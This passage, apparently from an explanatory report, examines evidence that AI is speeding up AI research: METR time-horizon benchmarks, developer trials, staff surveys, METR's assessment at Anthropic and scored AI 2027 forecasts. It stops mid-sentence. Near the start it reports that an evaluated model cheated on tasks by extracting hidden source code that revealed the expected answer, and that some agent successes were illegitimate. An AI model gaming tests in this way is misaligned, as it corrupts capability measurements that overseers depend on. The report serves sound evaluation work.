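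The human times are least reliable for the same long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. The agents' successes on these tasks are also less trustworthy. Metavert cites a May report in which METR found that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

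METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

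That difference suggests another reason horizons have grown so fast. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and it has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. A computer can also check the answers to METR's older tasks. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from companies training their models on similar work, with little help from AI in the research itself.

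### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but on average the developers thought it had made them roughly 20% faster.

The trial was small, and its subjects knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. It provides little evidence about newer tools or about people working on unfamiliar code. Its more lasting result is that skilled people can misjudge whether AI helps them. Some employees of AI companies came to expect an intelligence explosion partly because AI seemed to speed up their own work, and they could have made the same mistake.

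METR (2026) described a follow-up that began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new ones finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals range from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

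A trial can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour. The full list then takes 74 hours instead of 100, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures 72 hours instead of 80, a saving of 10%.

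Other problems made the comparison even harder. METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also thinks developers got more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much more.

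The two trials don't show how fast AI's usefulness was growing. The original developers' result moved by 37 percentage points in less than a year, but the second result comes from only ten people, who chose their tasks differently.

### Asking workers about value

Because randomised trials had become difficult to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median reported speedup was threefold.

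The difference between speed and value matters for AI research. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days, but the project hardly benefits if the display wasn't worth two days' work. Asking how much AI speeds up work can therefore make it look more useful than it is, and METR thinks value is closer to what an AI company needs to know about its staff.

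Asked the same question about each date, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and they expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. The March 2025 figure is a recollection of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The respondents and the trial's participants were doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial is a good reason to doubt the recollection.

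The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many other respondents came from its staff's networks. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

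Even if the value of people's work really doubled, the pace of AI progress would not double while experiments remained a bottleneck. A doubling is also only half the fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used, though their figure came from Anthropic staff, who may get more out of AI than most technical workers do.

### Research that needs judgement

An agent that replaced a researcher would have to decide what is worth studying and whether the results mean anything. METR's November tests included work of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is the job of METR's own researchers. Its staff found none of the designs useful. On another task, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had also included a set of conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, along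 with a contest in training a small language model quickly.

These results bear on the forecast behind *AI 2027*, in which most of the acceleration after the superhuman coder comes from better research taste. An agent can complete very long coding tasks and still produce evaluations that nobody wants. But the results describe models at one moment and don't show how quickly their judgement is improving. It might improve slowly because companies have no automatic way to score it, or quickly once someone finds a good proxy that can be scored.

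Difficult tests with automatic or expert scoring may not settle the question either. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark that covers recursive self-improvement along with fields such as chip design and law. The best model scored 12% overall, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but an overall score across so many fields is weak evidence of whether AI could run an AI laboratory.

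### Why high scores and weak productivity gains coexisted

In 2025 METR found that AI could do tasks that take people an hour or two, but also that using it slowed experienced developers down. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the second result to mean that AI tools weren't generally capable. The findings are compatible because the first is about which tasks AI can do and the second is about how it affects developers' speed.

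The horizon tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of an existing project. METR's human completion times come from contractors who are new to the work, and someone who knows the code might finish far sooner. The developers in the trial knew their code in this way, unlike the agents. Real projects also have standards that software can't easily check, such as whether other people can maintain the code. In separate work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

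Failed attempts also waste time. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand, while writing instructions for an agent and checking its work takes 35 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the developer redoes the failures, the average is 65 minutes, longer than doing the task by hand. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average falls to 47 minutes. A model can therefore slow people down on tasks at its 50% horizon.

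People who expected a fast takeoff mostly cited the horizon trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A Google DeepMind engineer said it introduced many people to the case that AI would be a big deal. The trend first appeared in March 2025, so it probably did more to spread the revived view than to start it.

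Sceptics have pointed to the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that horizon charts, which track the length of tasks AI can complete, badly exaggerate what AI can do inside AI companies. By his account, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

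Some of that gap comes from the unit of measurement. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four. The longer horizons in his comparison are also extrapolations from another index, because METR had no reliable measurements for the newest models.

Naam also says that AI is improving much more slowly on real tasks than on benchmarks, but whether that holds here depends on the level of reliability required. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That implies a doubling about every five months,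 almost as fast as on METR's benchmark. On the same curves, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two groups of tasks, and the 80% estimates extrapolate well beyond the data.

If the pattern is real, which horizon matters more depends on how easily a company can check the work. When software can check whether an experiment succeeded, agents can try many times and keep what works. But GPT-5 always failed on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so retrying could have raised its success rate there from about half to two-thirds at most. When a researcher has to judge every result, each failure takes up the researcher's time, and an agent that succeeds on half its attempts may save very little.

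## Measurements inside the AI companies

The best evidence about the feedback loop is inside the AI companies, which is where OpenAI's success rates for its research agents come from. An AI company knows how much of its research its models do, how it divides its chips between experiments and training, and how good its unreleased models are. Outsiders mostly rely on what the company tells them about these things. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

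### Code, tasks and staff surveys

The companies' own figures mostly measure how much work AI does. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output was flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models started working on their own for longer. Claude now writes much of the code, while the engineer directs and reviews it.

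Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Code is also only part of research. If coding and the rest of research matter equally, eight times as much coding would multiply research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. METR similarly concluded in a note that the eightfold figure made an uplift of more than twofold plausible.

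Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does across all the company's AI research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people oversee it. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but fully autonomous in none of the areas Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

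The index is weak evidence about the speed of research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to check what it does. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but it could have happened without much change in the pace of progress.

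OpenAI has published less about its overall speed. It says it is "making strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The success rates it reported for its agents show that they can do more research tasks than before, but not how much faster its models are improving as a result.

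Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. *wunan's shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, cites results from an earlier Anthropic system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. The card reportedly gave a median uplift of twofold among heavy users and a mean above threefold. One commenter rejected these numbers because developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

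In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. This second criticism matters more for the feedback loop, because an AI that never works alone can still make a company's researchers several times faster.

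By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reports. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the whole company.

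### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what the company's models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the version in force since July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automating AI research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

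80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's later estimates were closer to twofold. It estimated the speedup at 1.5-fold or more in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

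### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's AI was improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with researchers. METR called this access to internal data "unprecedented". It published its findings on 5 November.

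For the first question, METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wrote that "Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the previous two years (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

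METR's overall conclusion was more cautious. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team also disagreed about some of the evidence.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had also done so during the earlier period. Steady growth helps explain why AI keeps improving, but compute growth would have had to speed up to explain why the rate of improvement doubled.

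The acceleration might have had other causes, such as Anthropic hiring a lot of people, acquiring valuable new data or making a research breakthrough. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thought such events could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. A single discovery usually raises AI ability once, after which progress returns to its old rate. But a new training method that gets better as a company spends more on it could keep progress above the old rate for a year or longer, with no contribution from AI.

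METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it called this number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level, and AI was responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, so the progress multiplier would be about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.2).

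Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helped them as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would speed up research well before it could replace researchers, but not the idea of a sudden start, in which little happens until an AI can do everything itself.

METR also published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, after reading both the public version and a private one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development.

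### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public can see the growth in the index, the finding about training compute and the staff polls, but not METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI or its analysis of what might slow progress down.

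The public evidence for the doubling in pace is therefore much stronger than that for the 80% attributed to AI. Outsiders can compare the trend METR reported with the scores of the models Anthropic has released, but they have to trust METR's judgement about the cause more than METR itself considers ideal. METR said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the unpublished evidence, so publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

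Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially damaging and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

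His explanation is reasonable, but a company preparing to sell shares might have other reasons to control the story. METR's independence gives its findings some weight. It runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of how it builds its models. McCandlish said this programme was separate from the 11-week assessment.

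### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The day after the report came out, she argued that if AI had doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold.

The first step separates software from computing power. Cotra measures AI capability as effective compute, so the growth rates of training compute and algorithm quality add. Suppose each had contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress:

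earlier pace = 0.5 (software) + 0.5 (training compute) = 1

doubled pace = 1.5 (software) + 0.5 (training compute) = 2

Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so software has to improve three times as fast as before. If software had contributed two-thirds of earlier progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimated 2.5 to 3 times, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it were uncertain.

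In the second step, Cotra calculated how much researchers' labour would have to increase to produce a given speedup in software progress. She assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, as Davidson and Houlden do in their growth model. Under that assumption, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

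The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring used to add enough labour to keep progress steady, but it is still growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra guessed that after several months the necessary uplift from AI might be about tenfold, although she said substantially more or less was plausible.

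A tenfold uplift in this sense means each researcher gets ten days' work done every day. Cotra stressed that this is more valuable than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because a team of ten gets less than ten times as much done as one person. She doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup through hiring, however many people it added.

### How far the estimate can move

The results of the first two steps can vary widely within METR's range. Like the example above, the table below assumes that software contributed half of earlier progress and that labour and experiments matter equally. It leaves out the third step.

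| Pace compared with before | Labour uplift if AI caused all of the speedup | Labour uplift if AI caused 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 1.9 times | 7.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 3 times | 25-fold | 7.7-fold |

At a pace of 1.9, lowering AI's share from 100% to 80% nearly halves the uplift. If other causes would have made software improve faster anyway, AI accounts for less of the speedup, and squaring the result magnifies the difference. The redacted evidence for the 80% is therefore especially important to Cotra's estimate.

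The relative importance of labour and experiments matters just as much. A pace of 1.9 requires software to improve 2.8 times as fast. If AI causes the whole speedup, the required uplift is just under fivefold when labour has twice the weight of experiments, and 22-fold when it has half their weight.

Cotra's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. At 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so a 2.8-fold increase would be impossible. If METR is right about the speedup and its cause, the strictest version of the compute objection is probably wrong, at least at Anthropic's present level of acceleration. Anthropic may instead have devoted much more computing power to experiments, since METR's public statement rules out faster growth only in training compute.

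The adjustment for ideas getting harder to find could be much larger than Cotra's. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year and research effort has to grow in proportion to it, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. After three months at 2.8 times the usual pace, efficiency would be 1.6 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Researchers would then need 1.6 times as much total effort to keep up that pace. If the increase had to come from labour alone, the 7.8-fold uplift in the table would have to rise to about 21-fold. After six months, it would have to be more than 50-fold.

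These results are well above anything Anthropic's staff have reported, which suggests that at least one assumption is wrong. Something else may have started the acceleration, with AI becoming the main cause only recently. The returns to research may be higher than Cunningham and colleagues assume, or AI may have made both researchers and experiments more productive.

Cotra noted that her estimate of about tenfold was surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement adds little support, because reasonable changes to her assumptions give answers anywhere from twofold to more than twentyfold. The staff reports are also weak evidence, as METR itself acknowledges.

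The comparison is more useful for showing that a large uplift in labour needn't speed up progress by the same amount. In Cotra's model, before ideas get harder to find, a twelvefold uplift makes software improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. The roughly sixfold uplift that staff reported with Mythos 5 makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even if their productivity did double in a few months, the pace of progress would have risen by only about 30%.

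### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its threshold. METR's central estimate from the index is 1.9, slightly below 2, but her reading depends on the policy's wording, which also requires Anthropic to act if it *expects* a doubling. With the trend this close to 2 and AI's contribution growing, it would be hard to argue that Anthropic did not expect one.

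The baseline is a stronger reason for doubt. The policy's baseline is the fastest rate of progress Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, while METR's is the average over a period of more than a year and a half. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, a 1.9-fold increase over METR's baseline would be only about a 1.6-fold increase over the policy's. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would also make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

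Crossing the threshold would trigger a commitment to stronger security and monitoring. It would not show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

### A faster pace and a faster-rising pace

Two companies that have just doubled their pace of progress look the same that day, even if one will hold the new pace and the other will keep doubling it every year. At the old pace, the first company's progress would be worth two years in each of the next two years. The second company's would be worth about 2.9 years in the first year and almost six in the second.

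The public evidence fits the first path at least as well as the second. 80,000 Hours describes Anthropic's test scores as a line that suddenly becomes about twice as steep around October 2025, which is a single change of slope. A self-sustaining acceleration would eventually make the line curve upwards. A year of scores from a small number of models is too little to distinguish the two, especially since the confidence interval for the change in slope runs from a factor of 1.5 to 2.8.

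Cotra expected the acceleration to compound, and she said a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her third step gives some support for compounding, since AI's help has to keep growing just to keep progress twice as fast. But that growth could come from Anthropic training each new model with more chips, and an acceleration that depended on more chips would not be self-sustaining.

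The test proposed by Cunningham and colleagues requires research to become about 15% more productive for every additional point on the Epoch index. Staff-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If labour and experiments matter equally, this would raise overall research productivity by about 41%, which would pass the test only if the newer model scores at most about 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5. To apply the test, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same scale and a better measure of productivity than a Slack poll.

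METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. But it said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. McCandlish took METR's findings to mean that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that development could accelerate further by default. At most, METR's work supports the conclusion that the loop had begun to matter and that nobody had found an obvious reason for it to stop.

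### What public data shows

According to thezvi, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. For example, if an index had been rising by ten points a year and one unusually good model added seven more, that year's total would be 17 points, or 1.7 times the usual amount, even though the pace before and after the jump had not changed.

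METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. All three were better than any public model and continued the steeper trend. Including unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7, the figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card, to 1.9. The increase is small, but the new models make it harder to explain the acceleration as one lucky jump.

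Adding unreleased models can also distort a trend. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after training it. If researchers date older models by their release and the newest ones by the end of their training, the last year will appear to contain 15 months of progress, and the pace will seem to have risen by a quarter even though it hasn't changed. A fair comparison uses the same kind of date throughout and ideally includes unreleased models from earlier years. METR's data included one unreleased model from 2022.

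The new models do not resolve Naam's complaint that AI improves much more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. METR similarly cautioned that its own result may exaggerate how fast AI is improving at messier work, because the index covers well-specified tasks that software or a language model can score. Anthropic could have doubled its pace on tasks with checkable answers while research judgement improved much less. METR also said its estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

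METR's findings cover only Anthropic, so they can't show whether the whole industry is accelerating or one company is catching up with or pulling away from its rivals. OpenAI's agent success rates measure something different, so they can't provide the missing comparison.

Revenue is a measure of the whole industry that doesn't depend on benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

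This can happen without any company growing faster than before. Suppose one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it earned most of the revenue. Revenue growth of this kind counts in favour of Christiano's expectation that AI would earn large sums before the most powerful systems arrived, but it is poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

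The gap between public and internal models matters because the slow-takeoff view also holds that outsiders would see the changes coming. When METR published its findings in November, Anthropic had finished training Model 2 three to four months earlier and still had not released it. At twice the old pace, that delay equals six to eight months of progress at the old pace. If the pace doubled again and the delay stayed the same, the public would be more than a year behind by the same measure.

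## Forecasts scored and experts surveyed

METR's findings at Anthropic also made it possible to score earlier forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors had made numerical forecasts of how much AI would speed up research by the end of 2026. Other researchers had expected a much smaller speedup.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events. For each prediction, the project estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a measure doubles in six months in the scenario but takes twelve months in reality, the pace is 50%. Overall progress in 2025 was between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace, and the project settled on roughly 65%.

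That figure depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
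| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade for time horizons is harder to interpret because the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace on a corrected line from the same model. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the published prediction, because readers in April 2025 saw only the faulty line.

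*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check from autumn 2025, had been more favorable. It found progress only about a month behind, since the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But the scenario had come out in early April, so five months of predicted progress had taken six. That is about 83% of the predicted pace, and after two years at that rate the delay would be about four months.

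In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped some older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the scenario's worst misses. It had also dropped older predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. The project's biggest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey it used. In the scenario China also merges its AI companies into a single national project, which had not happened.

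If progress kept running at 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would take over all of a leading company's coding in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Even with a harsh grade, then, that milestone would come less than a year late. The takeoff that follows would also take longer. In the scenario it happens during 2027, but the AI Futures Project calculated in February that at 65% of the pace it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these dates assume that a takeoff like the scenario's will follow. The grades can't test that assumption, because they cover the years before the takeoff, when the scenario looks much like a forecast by someone who expects no takeoff.

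### The shortfall in research speed

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres, and that the self-assessed score was only 17% for the most important prediction, how much AI would speed up AI research.

Kokotajlo replied that the figure was low because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in April 2025. He said AI's contribution had since grown about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. Lifland replied that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted. He probably meant 17% of the predicted pace, since 17% slower would be 83%, which doesn't fit his explanation of why the figure was so low.

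An invented example shows how Kokotajlo's explanation works. Suppose the authors thought AI made software research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.6 times by the following February. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.35. The speedup grew by 0.3, as predicted. But measured from the original estimate of 1.3, it grew by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain.

Kokotajlo is right that this differs from progress at 17% of the expected speed. The mistake still matters because a lower starting point delays every later milestone. In the example, AI's help in February is 0.25 below the prediction. At the predicted rate of growth, it would take another eight months to catch up.

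He also pointed out that AI companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's figures, and he considered revenue closely related to real-world ability. The blog's author agreed that about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together was remarkable for such a young technology, but still thought it low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

METR's report reversed *AI 2027*'s worst grade. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. METR's index figure of 1.9 implies a slightly lower factor of 1.6, while a full doubling of Anthropic's pace would give 1.7.

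The scenario's figure covers only software research, which AI makes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software had contributed half of Anthropic's earlier progress, METR's central estimates imply that AI was already making software research about 2.1 times as fast in October. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. AI would then be making software research about 1.4 times as fast, still well short of the scenario's figure.

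The five-month lead also comes from one measure at one company. Naam compared the scenario with the tasks OpenAI's agents do in their everyday work and found that, between June and October, the length of task they completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario implied. Progress may be ahead of schedule on work that is easy to score but behind on messier work.

### How the authors' dates moved

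*AI 2027* was never quite its authors' central forecast. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). *AI 2027* explains, in a note added in November 2025, that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year at publication, but that their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a little before it.

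Their later forecasts use slightly different milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A superhuman AI researcher also makes human researchers dispensable, so it normally comes later.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
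| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Just before METR's report | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates at the start of 2026 were already the result of a large move in the other direction. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model, and with Lifland's inputs the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Most of the five years came from changes to the model:

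- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. The old model had not properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find, and it also contained a bug.
- Counting experiment compute as an input to research added about a year.
- Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about another year.
- New estimates of other inputs added the last year. Of this, about seven months came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

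So the longer timelines of 2025 came mainly from correcting mistakes. It counts in the forecasters' favour that they published an unwelcome result about their best-known work. But the mistakes are also a reason to distrust the original dates, since economists' growth models had long allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo said the new model clashed with his intuition that events would follow *AI 2027* a year or two late, but he mostly went with the model.

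In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both men's dates about a year and a half earlier. New models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He had also thought that an automated coder would need an 80% success rate on tasks lasting three years. He lowered this to one year because he was impressed by a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his date about six months earlier.

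### What the August forecast depended on

By August the project had two more ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolated revenue, and the other extrapolated coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. The second method assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Subtracting one leaves only the part of the speed that comes from AI. The time remaining is

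doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Holding the last two fixed and varying the first gives very different dates:

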